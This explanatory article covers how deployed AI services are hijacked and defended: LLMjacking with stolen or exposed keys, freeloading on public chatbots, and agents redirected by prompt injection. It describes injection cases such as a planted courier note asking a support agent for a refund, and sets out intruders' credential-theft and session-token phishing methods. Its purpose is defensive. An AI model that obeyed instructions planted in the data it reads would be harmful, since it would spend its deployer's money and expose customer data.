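# Preventing attackers from hijacking and repurposing deployed AI services

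## What it means to hijack a deployed AI service

A deployed AI service is a model that people or programs can use, together with the software, accounts and tools around it. The model is typically a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text in reply. Typically, a provider such as OpenAI or Amazon's cloud division hosts the model and charges for access, usually per token (a word or part of one). A deployer, such as a bank or a shop, pays to use the model and builds a service on it. The users are the deployer's customers or staff.

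Hijacking a deployed AI service means using it for purposes that its deployer never agreed to. An attacker can steal access that the deployer pays for, use an open interface for work outside its purpose, or plant text that misleads an agent (a model that can act through tools such as a mailbox or a payment system). Unlike other attacks on machine learning, such as corrupting a model's training data, none of these methods requires the attacker to alter or copy the model. This is a large part of why hijacking is hard to prevent, since a hijacker's request looks like any other request at most points along its route.

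### One request, from sign-in to refund

Suppose a shop's website has a support assistant that answers questions from signed-in customers. It also has tools to look up orders and issue refunds of up to 50 pounds, and these make it an agent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents as programs that take in information and "undertake self-directed actions in service of a larger, externally-specified goal". Here the shop specified the goal of settling the customer's complaint.

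When a customer writes to a shop that her kettle arrived cracked, the shop's application has to establish who sent the message before passing it to any model. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. When the customer signs in, the service opens a session or issues an access token, a string of characters that her browser then sends with every message. The application checks that string, finds the account it belongs to, and looks up the account's permissions and usage limits. Only the shop can do this, because it holds the customer account records.

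The application next places the customer's message after the system prompt, the shop's standing instructions to the model, to form the text that the model will read. Many companies then send this text through a gateway, a server that handles every request to a model. The gateway can count requests, cap spending and scan the text. It can identify the application that sent a request, but it has only the customer information that the application passes along.

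The request reaches the provider with an API key, a secret that identifies the shop's account. The provider can check that the key is valid and that the account has quota left, and it records the tokens against that account. It cannot see who is using the key, so the woman with the kettle, a shop employee trying something out and a thief with a copy of the key all look to it like the shop. Unlike the shop, though, the provider can compare traffic across all its customers.

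The model then reads the text and produces either an answer or a request to use a tool. It has no list of accounts and no independent way to confirm who wrote any sentence in the text. It may decline a request because of its training or the system prompt, but that tendency is weaker than a check. If the model requests a 30-pound refund, ordinary software carries it out. This software can confirm that the order exists, belongs to the signed-in customer and hasn't already been refunded, but it can't determine why the model requested the refund. The result goes back into the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model has an answer for the customer.

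A mistake at one step can surface at another. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of web applications built on language models, gives a hypothetical example. An online shop's order system sends its assistant hidden fields that the web page never displays, including session identifiers and internal customer numbers. Someone who asks the assistant about the technical details of an order can read them in the reply. This requires no break-in, because the order system gave the model data the customer had no right to see, and the model included it in its summary.

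### Authentication, authorisation and guardrails

Authentication checks who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. The shop authenticates the customer when she signs in, and it authorises her to see only her own orders. Programs need the same two checks. The provider authenticates the shop's application by its key, and the refund system has to check what the assistant is allowed to do with money. Security engineers try to follow least privilege, which means giving each identity only the permissions its task needs. The assistant, for example, needs permission to issue small refunds but not to change the bank details on an account.

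A guardrail is a control on what a model may be asked or may answer. The system prompt can serve as one, for example by telling the model to answer only questions about orders. Another is a content filter, a separate program that classifies requests or answers and blocks some of them. Authentication and authorisation usually depend on facts that a computer can look up, such as whether a key is on the list. Guardrails depend on what language means, so they block some acceptable requests and answers and allow some prohibited ones, and a determined user can keep rewording a blocked request.

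If the shop writes the 50-pound refund limit only into the system prompt, the limit is a guardrail and holds as long as the model follows it. If the refund software rejects anything above 50 pounds, the limit is part of authorisation, and nothing typed into the chat window can change it. Even then, it caps only the size of a refund, so a payment of 49 pounds to the wrong person still goes through.

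Authentication also has a gap, because it verifies accounts rather than people. Hou and colleagues describe operators who switch accounts as each free allowance runs out. Every request may pass the check even though the operator's total use far exceeds what the service allows one user.

### Stolen access, and the word LLMjacking

A thief who copies the shop's API key bypasses most of the path described above by calling the provider directly. These calls involve no customer sign-in, system prompt about orders or refund software, and the provider sees a valid key.

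Sysdig, a cloud-security company, named this kind of theft LLMjacking. Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, published on 6 May, described intruders who stole cloud credentials (secrets that prove an identity to a computer) from a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. The intruders used these credentials to try to reach Claude models hosted by the victim's cloud provider, and their software could test credentials for ten different AI services. Brucato also found signs that they meant to sell the access. Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, explains that the name follows cryptojacking and proxyjacking, older schemes in which intruders use other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency or their connections to relay traffic.

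The meaning of "LLMjacking" has since broadened. In September 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* defined it as "an attacker obtaining access to an LLM illegally", most often with stolen credentials. By February 2026, Morin's definition also included exposed endpoints, which are model servers that their owners have left reachable from the internet. Attackers can use these servers without stealing credentials if the servers don't require any. Under both definitions, the attacker uses someone else's paid access to a language model, or the computing power behind it, without permission.

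Intruders have also changed what they do with the access. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, from September 2026, Morin recalled that in about 24 months the practice had gone from getting help with college homework to building an attack tool. The tool ran on an exposed model server, and Sysdig's researchers saw its makers testing it but did not see them use it against anyone, so it is evidence of intent more than of damage.

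The deployer suffers first because it gets the bill, which came to nearly $1 million for one organisation, according to research by Google and its security firm Mandiant summarised in *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026). Brucato points out that an intruder who uses up the account's quota also locks the paying organisation out of its own models. In the shop's case, the support assistant would stop answering.

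Whether the thief can also reach data depends on what the stolen credential gives access to. A key that works only for the model does not expose the shop's order records. General cloud credentials may expose much more, and Morin warns in particular about servers that connect models to a company's files and databases.

In *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, Markovic (2026) reports that attackers built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Harm to outsiders is harder to trace because the owner of a hijacked account often cannot tell what the model wrote. Brucato found that the standard activity log on Amazon's Bedrock service omits prompts and answers unless the customer sets up extra logging.

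### Using an open service for something else

A visitor who asks a shop's AI assistant to write a computer program hasn't stolen anything. The chat window is for customers, the visitor has signed in like any other customer, and the model can write the program.

One such request costs the shop almost nothing, but it becomes a problem when somebody automates it. Hou and colleagues cite a project, reported by the web-hosting company Vercel, that turned the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a back end for programmers' coding tools. They define "LLM service freeloading" as repackaging free access, which a provider or deployer meant for its own website or app, as an independent interface that other programs can call. They found 513 open-source projects that do this, drawing on 64 services, and 93 per cent of the project repositories dated from 2026. The count covers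 only public code and does not measure how much the projects use these services.

Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could consult, 58 explicitly prohibit at least one of the practices involved in this misuse, such as automated access or account sharing. But a rule in the terms of service doesn't block any requests unless someone builds a check to enforce it. Authentication confirms only that the visitor has an account, and authorisation confirms only that the account may use the chat. Guardrails are needed to check whether the conversation fits the service's purpose.

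Off-purpose use is broader than what Hou and colleagues measured, which excludes paid access and cases where the content is the only misuse. For example, somebody might use the shop's assistant to write fraudulent letters by hand, one at a time. This would cost the shop little but harm the people who received the letters. In freeloading, by contrast, the loss falls on whoever pays for the model, which is the deployer in a case like Chipotle's and the provider when the free allowance is the provider's own.

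### An agent misled by what it reads

In the remaining kind of hijacking, the attacker may never use the service directly. The assistant reads more than customers' messages. To deal with the cracked kettle, it opens the order record, which might contain a note from the courier or a comment from an outside seller. Either of them could write a sentence there asking the assistant to refund a different order.

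The model may well act on an instruction planted in its data. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of LLM applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. The system prompt, the customer's complaint and the courier's note all reach the model as text. Vassilev's team compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a website passes a visitor's input to its database and the database runs part of it as a command. Singh and colleagues explain that the newer problem is worse because a database executes commands that follow a formal syntax, while a language model responds to the meaning of ordinary sentences, so no particular set of characters marks an instruction.

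Every check can pass in such a case, because the customer is honest, the key belongs to the shop, and the refund is under 50 pounds. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, meaning that someone who lacks its legitimate authority has tricked it into using that authority on their behalf.

Vassilev and colleagues note that a third party mounts this kind of attack and that the person harmed is often the system's primary user. With the shop assistant, the shop could lose the money it refunds, or a customer's address could be exposed. The attack can also harm outsiders. For example, the NIST taxonomy describes the possibility of a mail assistant reading a malicious message and sending similar ones to everyone in its user's address book.

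### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the NIST taxonomy

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are different attacks, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreak is a request worded to make the model produce what its rules forbid. NIST's glossary lists it as a kind of direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's main user. A prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though the text's author has no authority to instruct the model. NIST defines it more technically, as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. It divides injections into direct ones, which the user types, and indirect ones, which arrive in a document or web page that the attacker controls.

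The request for a 20-pound refund in the courier's note breaks no rule about content, since the assistant is meant to issue refunds, and a filter for harmful language would not flag it. The problem is who wrote the request. By contrast, a customer who coaxes the assistant into producing abuse is entitled to address it but is asking for something forbidden. The categories overlap when a customer's message overrides the system prompt to get forbidden output, and Vassilev and colleagues also list jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect injection.

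Their taxonomy, whose current edition dates from March 2025, does not cover everything that a deployer would call hijacking. It leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to traditional cybersecurity, which is where a stolen API key belongs. The wording on off-purpose use has changed between editions. The previous edition, by NIST (2024), had a category of "abuse violations", in which an attacker "repurposes a GenAI system's intended use to achieve their own objectives". That description would fit the Chipotle chatbot, although the examples given with it concern hate speech, incitement and cyberattacks. NIST's news release on that edition used nearly the same phrase for a different attack, planting false information in a source that an AI system reads.

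The 2025 edition replaces the phrase with "misuse enablement", which it defines as "a circumvention of technical restrictions imposed by the AI system's owner". Commentary still refers to repurposing. Cisco, which employs two of the co-authors, describes misuse violations as ones that "repurpose the capabilities of generative AI" to create harmful content. The new formal definition is narrower than the old one. It covers a visitor who gets round the shop's instruction to discuss only orders, because Vassilev and colleagues count system prompts among the technical restrictions. But if the shop never wrote that instruction, a visitor who has the assistant write code has not circumvented any restriction, even though the shop still pays for the tokens.

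## Keys and identities: who may call the model

The shop's API key is a long random string. The provider generated it when the shop opened its account, and a developer copied it into the application's settings. The application sends it with every request.

The application never proves that it is the shop's. It only sends the string, which works for anyone who has a copy. Security engineers call such a secret a bearer credential. Red Sky Alliance, a security firm, points out that when a thief calls a model on Amazon's Bedrock service with a stolen but valid identity, the call is "at the API level, indistinguishable from legitimate use".

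Stealing a key also leaves the original in place, so the shop's assistant keeps working. Ordinary work leaves more copies on laptops and build servers, in backups, and in messages to contractors. Unless the provider sets an expiry date, every copy stays valid until somebody cancels the key, so one made three years ago may still work.

### Tokens issued to a verified program

Short-lived tokens replace the permanent key. Suppose the shop's application runs on a cloud platform. Because the platform started the application, it can confirm the application's identity. The application asks the platform for a signed statement of that identity and sends it to a token service that the model's provider trusts. The token service verifies the platform's signature and checks that the application is on a list the shop drew up. If both checks pass, the service returns a token that carries the application's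 permissions and expires after a fixed time, often an hour. The application attaches the token to its requests as it would a key, and repeats the exchange before the token expires.

With a key, the shop proves its identity once, at sign-up, and the key then works for years. A token lasts only an hour, after which the program has to prove its identity again. Developers therefore have no lasting secret to paste into a file, and a token found in last month's backup no longer works.

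An ordinary token is still a bearer credential, so anyone who copies it from a log or from the program's memory can use it in the minutes before it expires. Stricter designs tie the token to a cryptographic key that never leaves the machine, so a copied token fails elsewhere. Even these designs don't help once an intruder controls the program itself, because the platform will still authenticate the program.

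Many companies also undo the benefit by downloading a permanent key file that lets a program request tokens from anywhere. Anyone who copies the file can request them too. In a 2026 notice quoted by PPC Land, Google Cloud warned customers that long-lived credentials without proper safeguards "remain a top security risk for unauthorized access".

### How intruders got in

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published with Mandiant on 2 November, describes how such thefts begin, based on cases Mandiant handled during the year. According to Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, the victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport. These organisations had called in professional responders, so the sample probably overrepresents big companies with big losses.

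Attackers most often got in with exposed or stolen cloud credentials, and The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes the variants. Some intruders didn't have to break into anything because they found model API keys in public repositories on GitHub, the code-sharing site.

Other attackers used a service account, which is an identity for a program rather than a person. In one case, the key to a service account carried broad permissions over a whole cloud project. In another, a group that Google tracks as UNC6993 used a misconfigured service account key to get into a cloud system, and from there gained access to a model's API. A program that makes nightly backups doesn't need to call a language model, so under least privilege, a thief who stole its key couldn't use it to call one either.

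UNC6993 also targeted people who were already signed in. It ran a fake sign-up page for a group of LLM users. The page sent visitors to the LLM service's real website and told them to copy a block of session data and paste it into the fake page. The block contained an active access token, which anyone can use without the password or a second factor, such as a code from a phone. In another case, an intruder with a corporate user's credentials generated new access keys, which programs use without a second factor.

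Once inside, intruders usually stole more credentials. They copied private code and searched it for passwords, read access logs for credentials to other cloud environments, and queried databases for more. Some abused the right to create tokens by issuing themselves temporary credentials for more powerful accounts. A company that has replaced all its keys with hour-long tokens is still exposed to this abuse, because the right to issue tokens doesn't expire after an hour.

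*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes an intruder who kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts while watching the victim's bill rise. If the deployer had cancelled only the leaked key, the intruder's newer accounts would still have worked.

### Ten seconds from theft to use

Replacing keys often would be a strong defence if thieves were slow. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) gives some evidence on their speed. The blogger and a colleague, Glenn Thorpe, run a small fleet of honeypots, machines that exist only to attract intruders. They stocked these machines with files of canary credentials, which are fake cloud credentials that raise an alarm when used.

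Between 29 August and 3 September 2026, six machines rented from Google's cloud collected 53 stolen credentials (the post gives this number in its summary, but 52 in its body). On the first day, a machine in Tokyo took seventeen sets of credentials and ten seconds later began trying them on the cheapest text model in Amazon's Bedrock service, making nineteen attempts. On the last day, a machine in Brussels took a single credential and tried it on the same model, also after ten seconds. Amazon refused all of these calls.

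These are the only two intervals hrbrmstr gives, so the ten-second figure describes two occasions, not all 53 thefts. Nor could hrbrmstr tell whether the six machines belonged to one person or to several who shared software. Since the honeypots handed out credentials on purpose, the study can't show how often real ones leak. The thieves' software looked for the settings files of AI coding assistants as well as ordinary cloud credentials, and it disguised its requests as visits from AI companies' web crawlers. Because the thieves chose such a cheap model, hrbrmstr suspects they were testing keys for resale, exploring what else the credentials could reach, or planning to use the model in bulk.

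Rotation, the practice of replacing a credential on a schedule and cancelling the old one, limits how long a stolen key works, but to prevent the first call a deployer would have to replace its keys every few seconds. If a key leaks at nine in the morning and the replacement job runs at night, as in hrbrmstr's example, the thief has a working key for most of a day. Hour-long tokens reduce that to an hour at most. But in one of the Google incidents, Sugue reports, an intruder made more than 500,000 model calls in less than eight hours, an average of over 60,000 an hour. The canary credentials were also temporary, and attackers still tried to use them.

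Authorisation stopped the calls. Amazon recognised each canary credential as genuine but refused the request because the identity behind it had a policy that denied every action. The shop's assistant needs an identity with some permissions, but most of a company's credentials don't need to call a model, and explicitly denying them that one action would not affect their owners' work.

### Narrowing what a stolen key can do

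Scoping a key means limiting what it can do even when it is valid, with the provider enforcing the limits. A key can be restricted to one service, so that a thief who finds the shop's key for sending email can't call a model with it. It can also be restricted to one model. The shop's assistant runs on a small, cheap model, and a key that works only for that model is of little use to someone who wants to resell access to the most expensive one. The thief can still run the small model as much as the account allows.

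A limit by network address makes the provider reject requests from anywhere but the shop's own servers. This limit comes closest to fixing the basic weakness of a bearer credential, because a stolen copy no longer works from the thief's machine. But it would not stop an intruder who is already inside the shop's cloud account and sends requests from there, as often happened in Mandiant's cases. Applications on cloud platforms may also change addresses from day to day. If the deployer handles this by allowing the platform's entire address range, it also allows requests from the platform's other customers, including any thief who rents a machine there.

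Broad permissions elsewhere can also undo narrow permissions on AI services. Sysdig investigated an intrusion that began with test credentials in publicly readable storage. The victim had apparently created the identity behind those credentials to automate some AI tasks, and had restricted what it could do on Bedrock. But it also had several read and write permissions on Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs, and the intruder gained administrator access within minutes. A Lambda program runs with its own permissions, so anyone allowed to change the program can act with those permissions, even if their own identity lacks them.

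An administrator's key has no useful limits. *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack* (Ahmed, September 2026) describes a case from FortiGuard Labs, a security research group, in which intruders used a leaked administrator key to subscribe to AI models on the victim's account and ran up charges for using them. Google outlined another intrusion, reported by SecurityBrief US, in which the intruder entered with an exposed GitHub access token, switched on AI services in the victim's cloud environment and then sought higher quotas for graphics hardware.

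Several of the victims in Google's November report had never activated the AI service that the intruders abused. A company that uses no AI models may therefore still be exposed, because an intruder with a sufficiently powerful credential can activate them in its cloud account. Restricting the keys of existing AI applications does not help such a company. It needs an account-wide rule that forbids activating AI services and that only a few people can lift. According to Sugue's summary, Google advises treating any unauthorised activation of an LLM service as a critical security incident.

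### The map keys that could call Gemini

Scoping a key requires knowing what it can do, and for some Google customers that changed without their knowledge. For years Google had told developers that some of its API keys were safe to publish. A website that displays a Google map, for instance, includes a key in the page's code, where any visitor can read it. PPC Land found that on 26 February 2026 the guidance for Firebase, Google's toolkit for building apps, still said that "API keys for Firebase services are not secret". Those keys identified a project for billing but did not control access to its data.

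The day before, Truffle Security, a company that specialises in finding leaked secrets, had shown that such keys could now call Gemini, Google's language model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains in a blog post how this happens. A developer creates a key and embeds it in a website to display maps, and at that stage the key is harmless. If somebody later enables the Gemini API on the same project, the published key also works for Gemini, and the developer receives no warning.

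Truffle's researchers searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of about 700 tebibytes of web pages, and found 2,863 working Google keys with this problem. According to Willison, they confirmed each one by requesting a list of available models from Google's service. The owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on the web since February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

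The count is a minimum because it covers only one archive and one provider's keys, and it doesn't measure thefts. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that nobody knew whether attackers had exploited the flaw. It also relayed a Reddit user's claim that a stolen Google Cloud key had produced $82,314 in charges in two days, compared with a usual $180 a month. The claim is unverified, and the post doesn't establish how the thief got the key.

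The fault lay in how Google decided what a key could do, since neither the developer who published the key nor the colleague who enabled Gemini had broken a rule. An unrestricted key worked for every service its project had enabled, so a key already on the web could gain permissions when someone changed a setting elsewhere. Under least privilege, a new service accepts no key until an administrator approves it. The case also shows a limit of secret scanning, which looks for secrets in places where they shouldn't be. A scanner that followed Google's own guidance would not have reported a map key in a web page.

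Google took some time to fix this. Truffle published after the customary 90 days' notice, and The Stack's *Banks* reports that Google was still working on the underlying cause in early February. Google then began revoking affected keys. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* describes a more lasting change later in the year. Gemini began to reject unrestricted keys, and Google announced that it would reject all standard keys by September 2026. Google introduced "auth keys" to replace them, each of which belongs to a service account.

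Truffle believes this fixes the core issue, and the reasoning is sound, since a key made for maps can no longer gain access to a model. A developer now has to create the model credential deliberately. But if a developer pastes an auth key into a web page, visitors can still copy it and do whatever its service account is allowed to do.

According to The Hacker News, Truffle advised checking which projects have AI services enabled and replacing any exposed keys, starting with the oldest, because developers were most likely to have published those under the earlier guidance. Replacing a key would have done little on its own if developers put the new one on the same public page, again without restrictions.

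### Keeping keys out of code

Developers leak keys mostly by writing them into files that are later shared or copied. A secret manager reduces these leaks by storing keys encrypted on a server, releasing them only to programs that have permission, and recording each release. The shop's application fetches its model key at startup, so its code contains only the key's name and copying the code doesn't expose the key.

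A secret manager protects keys only as well as its permissions limit who can read them. In its November cases, according to The Hacker News, Google saw intruders who had already acquired a powerful identity take API keys and database passwords from victims' secret managers. The managers worked as designed, because the identity was entitled to those secrets. An application also has to hold its key in memory to use it, so an intruder who controls the application can get the key without access to the manager.

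Secret scanning finds keys that end up in code despite other precautions. Many providers give their keys a recognisable beginning and a fixed length, which a scanner can search for. A scanner that runs on the developer's machine, or checks code as it arrives at the repository, can block the file before anybody else sees it. A scanner that examines public repositories finds keys only after they are exposed, and thieves scan those repositories too. It can alert the key's owner to cancel the key, but thieves may already have copied it.

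Deleting the key from the file doesn't help either. Git, the system in which most programmers keep their code, stores every earlier version, so the key remains in the project's history. *ИИ больше не нужно учить взламывать. Он сам понимает, где искать пароли* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from 1 December, describes how easily AI can find a deleted Amazon key in that history. Deleted keys had some protection when a person had to read through old versions to find them. An AI agent can do that reading at little cost, so the only safe response to a leak is to cancel the key.

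Private repositories need scanning too. Developers tend to be less careful with secrets in code that only colleagues can see, and several of the intruders Mandiant describes searched such code after breaking in. hrbrmstr advises treating any AI key as potentially compromised if it has ever been on a disk that a web server can reach.

### Phishing-resistant sign-in and what comes after it

People's accounts matter as much as programs' keys, since anyone who signs in to an administrator's account on the provider's website can create any number of keys. Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires something besides the password, commonly a code from a phone. This stops a thief who has only the password, but a convincing fake sign-in page can collect both the password and the code and relay them to the real site within seconds.

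Phishing-resistant MFA blocks this attack. The user has a passkey or a small hardware device, which holds a private cryptographic key. At sign-in the website sends a random challenge, and the device signs it together with the address of the site the browser is actually visiting. If that site is fake, the signature contains the wrong address and the real site rejects it, even if the user doesn't notice the fake. Google recommends this form of sign-in for identity systems, cloud consoles and developer platforms.

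UNC6993's fake portal got round it without interfering with the sign-in. Victims signed in on the genuine website, so a passkey would have worked as designed, and the website would have issued a valid session token, which the victims then gave away. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* describes other attackers who persuade people to hand over their credentials and session cookies, then use them to bypass MFA. Session cookies do the same job as these tokens, and users receive both after passing the sign-in check, so the check doesn't stop an attacker who obtains one.

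Shorter sessions limit how long a stolen token works, and tying the session to the user's device can make a copied token useless. A provider can also ask for the passkey again before anyone creates an API key or enables a new service, so that an attacker with a stolen session can browse the account but not gain lasting access. None of these measures applies to programs that call a model with a plain API key, because nobody is present to touch the hardware device. Even if a company has excellent MFA for its staff, anyone who finds its API key in a public repository can use the key without MFA.

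### What thieves do with the keys

Muncaster reports that Google has begun to see a division of labour between intruders who steal access and others who combine it and resell it to criminal customers. Many buyers who have never looked at a company's systems may therefore use its leaked key.

Amazon's threat intelligence team described another use on 13 November 2026. *Pirater pour survivre* (Baba Aissa, 2026) recounts that criminals had turned an open-source tool, which companies use to test their own security, into a means of stealing keys to AI models. They then used the stolen keys to run their own AI agents. The tool needs a model to run, so the criminals can use each stolen key to search for more and leave earlier victims with the bill. The owner of a leaked key may therefore be supplying the computing for attacks on other companies.

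Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* explains that Amazon's evidence comes from decoy servers. It shows what the agents attempted, but not how many real companies lost keys. The agents looked for internet-facing installations of LiteLLM, a gateway, and Dify, a platform for building applications on language models. Such programs hold the keys they use to call model providers and other services, so a thief who breaks into one can get keys to several companies' services at once.

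## Open model servers, gateways and spending limits

An attacker doesn't need to steal a key if the model server doesn't require one. This happens mostly when deployers run a model themselves instead of renting access. They download a model with published weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it with a program such as Ollama or vLLM. Any program that can connect to the server can then send it text and get an answer.

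### How a private server ends up on the internet

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from programs on the same machine, so it doesn't require a password. This suits a developer working alone. To share the model with a colleague, the developer changes a setting so that the server accepts requests from other machines. It still doesn't require a password, so anyone who can connect to the server can use the model. On an office network behind a firewall, that is limited to colleagues, but on a rented cloud machine with a public address and no firewall rule, it includes everyone on the internet.

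The colleague gets her answers, so nothing looks wrong. But strangers can find the server through Shodan or Censys, search engines that scan the internet's addresses and list the services that respond. Attackers use them to look for targets, as do security teams trying to find machines their own organizations have forgotten.

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), a report by the firm Pillar Security, lists the mistakes that attackers look for: model servers without authentication, test systems with public addresses, and customer-support chatbots with neither authentication nor a limit on requests. The list also includes open servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. An open model server lets attackers use its computing power, while an open MCP server can let them do whatever its tools allow, such as accessing a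 company's files or running commands.

The owner of an exposed server may never see a suspicious bill, because a GPU machine rented by the hour costs the same whether it is idle or answering a stranger's questions. The owner notices only that the model has become slow. Spending limits therefore do little to protect self-hosted models, which need a firewall rule or a password instead.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

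Pillar used honeypots to measure the demand for exposed AI servers between December 2025 and January 2026. The honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. Cohen and Fogel traced part of this traffic to a three-stage business. Bots scanned the internet for exposed servers, a second set of machines tested the servers the bots found, and a marketplace sold access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40 to 60 per cent.

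On average, the tests came two to eight hours after public scanning activity. That is slower than the ten seconds hrbrmstr measured for stolen credentials, but a company that checks its public addresses once a month would still be too slow to respond. The testers also tried the kind of placeholder keys that programmers enter during development and forget to replace, and a server that accepts one of these is barely better protected than a server with no key.

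The 35,000 sessions were recorded on honeypots, so they don't show how many real servers the operation hijacked. The daily average depends on how many honeypots Pillar ran, so it doesn't show how often a single server is likely to be targeted. It is also unclear whether all the sessions belong to one operation. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in 'Operation Bizarre Bazaar'* attributes all of them to the resale business, but Cohen and Fogel also describe a separate campaign, probably by someone else, that was exploring MCP servers and made up 60 per cent of all attack traffic by late January. If the total includes that campaign, the resale business accounted for only some of the 35,000 sessions.

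Pillar sells software that finds exposed AI systems, so it has a reason to present the danger as large, but its main advice costs nothing. It recommends requiring authentication on every model server and keeping MCP servers off the public internet. For a chatbot that has to be public, it recommends rate limits and usage caps because, it says, these attackers prefer undefended targets.

### What a gateway adds

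Ollama and similar programs concentrate on running the model, so deployers often put a gateway in front to control who uses it. The same gateway can also control access to models rented from a provider. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) describe a gateway sold by their employer, VotalAI. It provides authentication, authorisation, routing, rate limiting and observability (records that show engineers what a system is doing).

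Suppose the shop now has three programs that call a model: the support assistant, a tool that drafts product descriptions, and a coding assistant for staff. Without a gateway, each program holds a key from the provider. If the shop adds a gateway, only the gateway holds the provider's key. It issues each program a separate key, often called a virtual key, that works only at the gateway.

When the description tool sends a request, the gateway uses the tool's virtual key to look up its rules. It checks the requested model against an allowlist, which for this tool contains a single cheap model. It then checks how many requests the tool has sent in the last minute and how much of its monthly quota is left. If the request passes these checks, the gateway replaces the virtual key with the provider's key and forwards the request. When the answer comes back, the gateway adds the tokens to the tool's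 running total and writes a line in its log.

If the description tool's key leaks, the thief gets access to one cheap model with a small quota, and the shop can cancel that key without affecting the support assistant. The shop can also see in the log which program's spending jumped, whereas without separate keys it would see only that its total bill had risen.

The allowlist and quota apply only to requests that pass through the gateway, so a thief who has the provider's key can bypass them by calling the provider directly. The shop can prevent this by having the provider accept its key only from the gateway's address. For a self-hosted model, a firewall can block direct calls by letting only the gateway connect to the model server.

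Criminals run gateways too, among them the resellers in Google Threat Intelligence Group's November report. One reseller charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a legitimate equivalent costs $100 to $250 (Duggan, 2026, *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*). Some intruders build the gateway on the victim's systems. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, one such intruder used its access to set up publicly reachable relays and offered models from several companies through them under a made-up brand.

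### When an intruder controls the gateway

Every request goes through the gateway, so if it crashes, all three of the shop's programs lose access to their models, even when the provider is working normally. Running two copies of the gateway solves that problem but not the security problem, because both copies hold the same keys.

SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026), published on 9 July, describes what an intruder can get from an AI gateway. The British security company Darktrace investigated a server named "LiteLLM-Proxy" in an organisation's Amazon cloud account. The server ran LiteLLM, an open-source gateway which thieves search for keys, and had permission to use Bedrock. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* dates the activity to 12 June and says gateways "aggregate cloud permissions,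 model access, and application workflows into a single control point".

The intruder used the server to mine cryptocurrency, which needs no AI model. Vijayan, in *AI gateways offer attackers the keys to the kingdom*, points out that the intruder could have used the same access to reach the connected models and data, or to move further into the organisation's cloud account. Darktrace's case is therefore evidence that ordinary intruders reach gateways, but only weak evidence of what they do with the models behind them. It also concerns a single server, and Darktrace sells products that detect such intrusions.

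If the intruder had wanted to use the models, its program could have called Bedrock directly, bypassing the gateway's allowlist and quotas. On Amazon's cloud, permissions of this kind belong to the whole machine, so any program running on it can use them. A deployer can reduce that risk by giving the machine permission to call only the models it serves, and by setting a spending limit with the provider.

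Attackers can achieve the same result without breaking into the machine by exploiting flaws in the gateway's software. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, reports that Google described attackers exploiting a LiteLLM vulnerability, CVE-2026-40217, to gain administrator rights. Duggan traces the flaw to the key-regeneration function, which let the holder of an ordinary virtual key turn it into an administrator key. Gateway administrators can raise quotas and create new keys, so every limit the gateway enforces depends on that function working correctly. Installing the corrected version fixes this flaw, but Muncaster quotes Google as expecting criminals to keep looking for others in "model routing middleware".

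A deployer that builds its own gateway from ready-made parts is still exposed to flaws in those parts. VotalAI's product, for example, uses components such as Kong, LiteLLM and Portkey. A flaw in one popular component can therefore affect companies that never installed it directly.

### Rate limits and the token bucket

A rate limit restricts how fast somebody can use a service. The simplest kind allows, for example, 60 requests in each minute by the clock. A program can still send 120 requests in about two seconds, with 60 in the last second of one minute and 60 in the first second of the next.

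Many gateways use a method called the token bucket instead. The tokens here are permits and have nothing to do with the pieces of text that a model processes, so "permit" is the clearer word. Each key has a bucket that holds at most *b* permits and refills at a steady rate of *p* permits a second. Every request uses up one permit, and when the bucket is empty the gateway rejects requests until it has refilled. Over any period of *t* seconds, a key can therefore make at most

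N = b + p × t

requests. With a bucket of 20 permits and a refill rate of one a second, the shop's assistant can answer 20 customers who write at the same moment. A thief with the same key can send 20 requests at once and then one a second, or 3,620 in the first hour.

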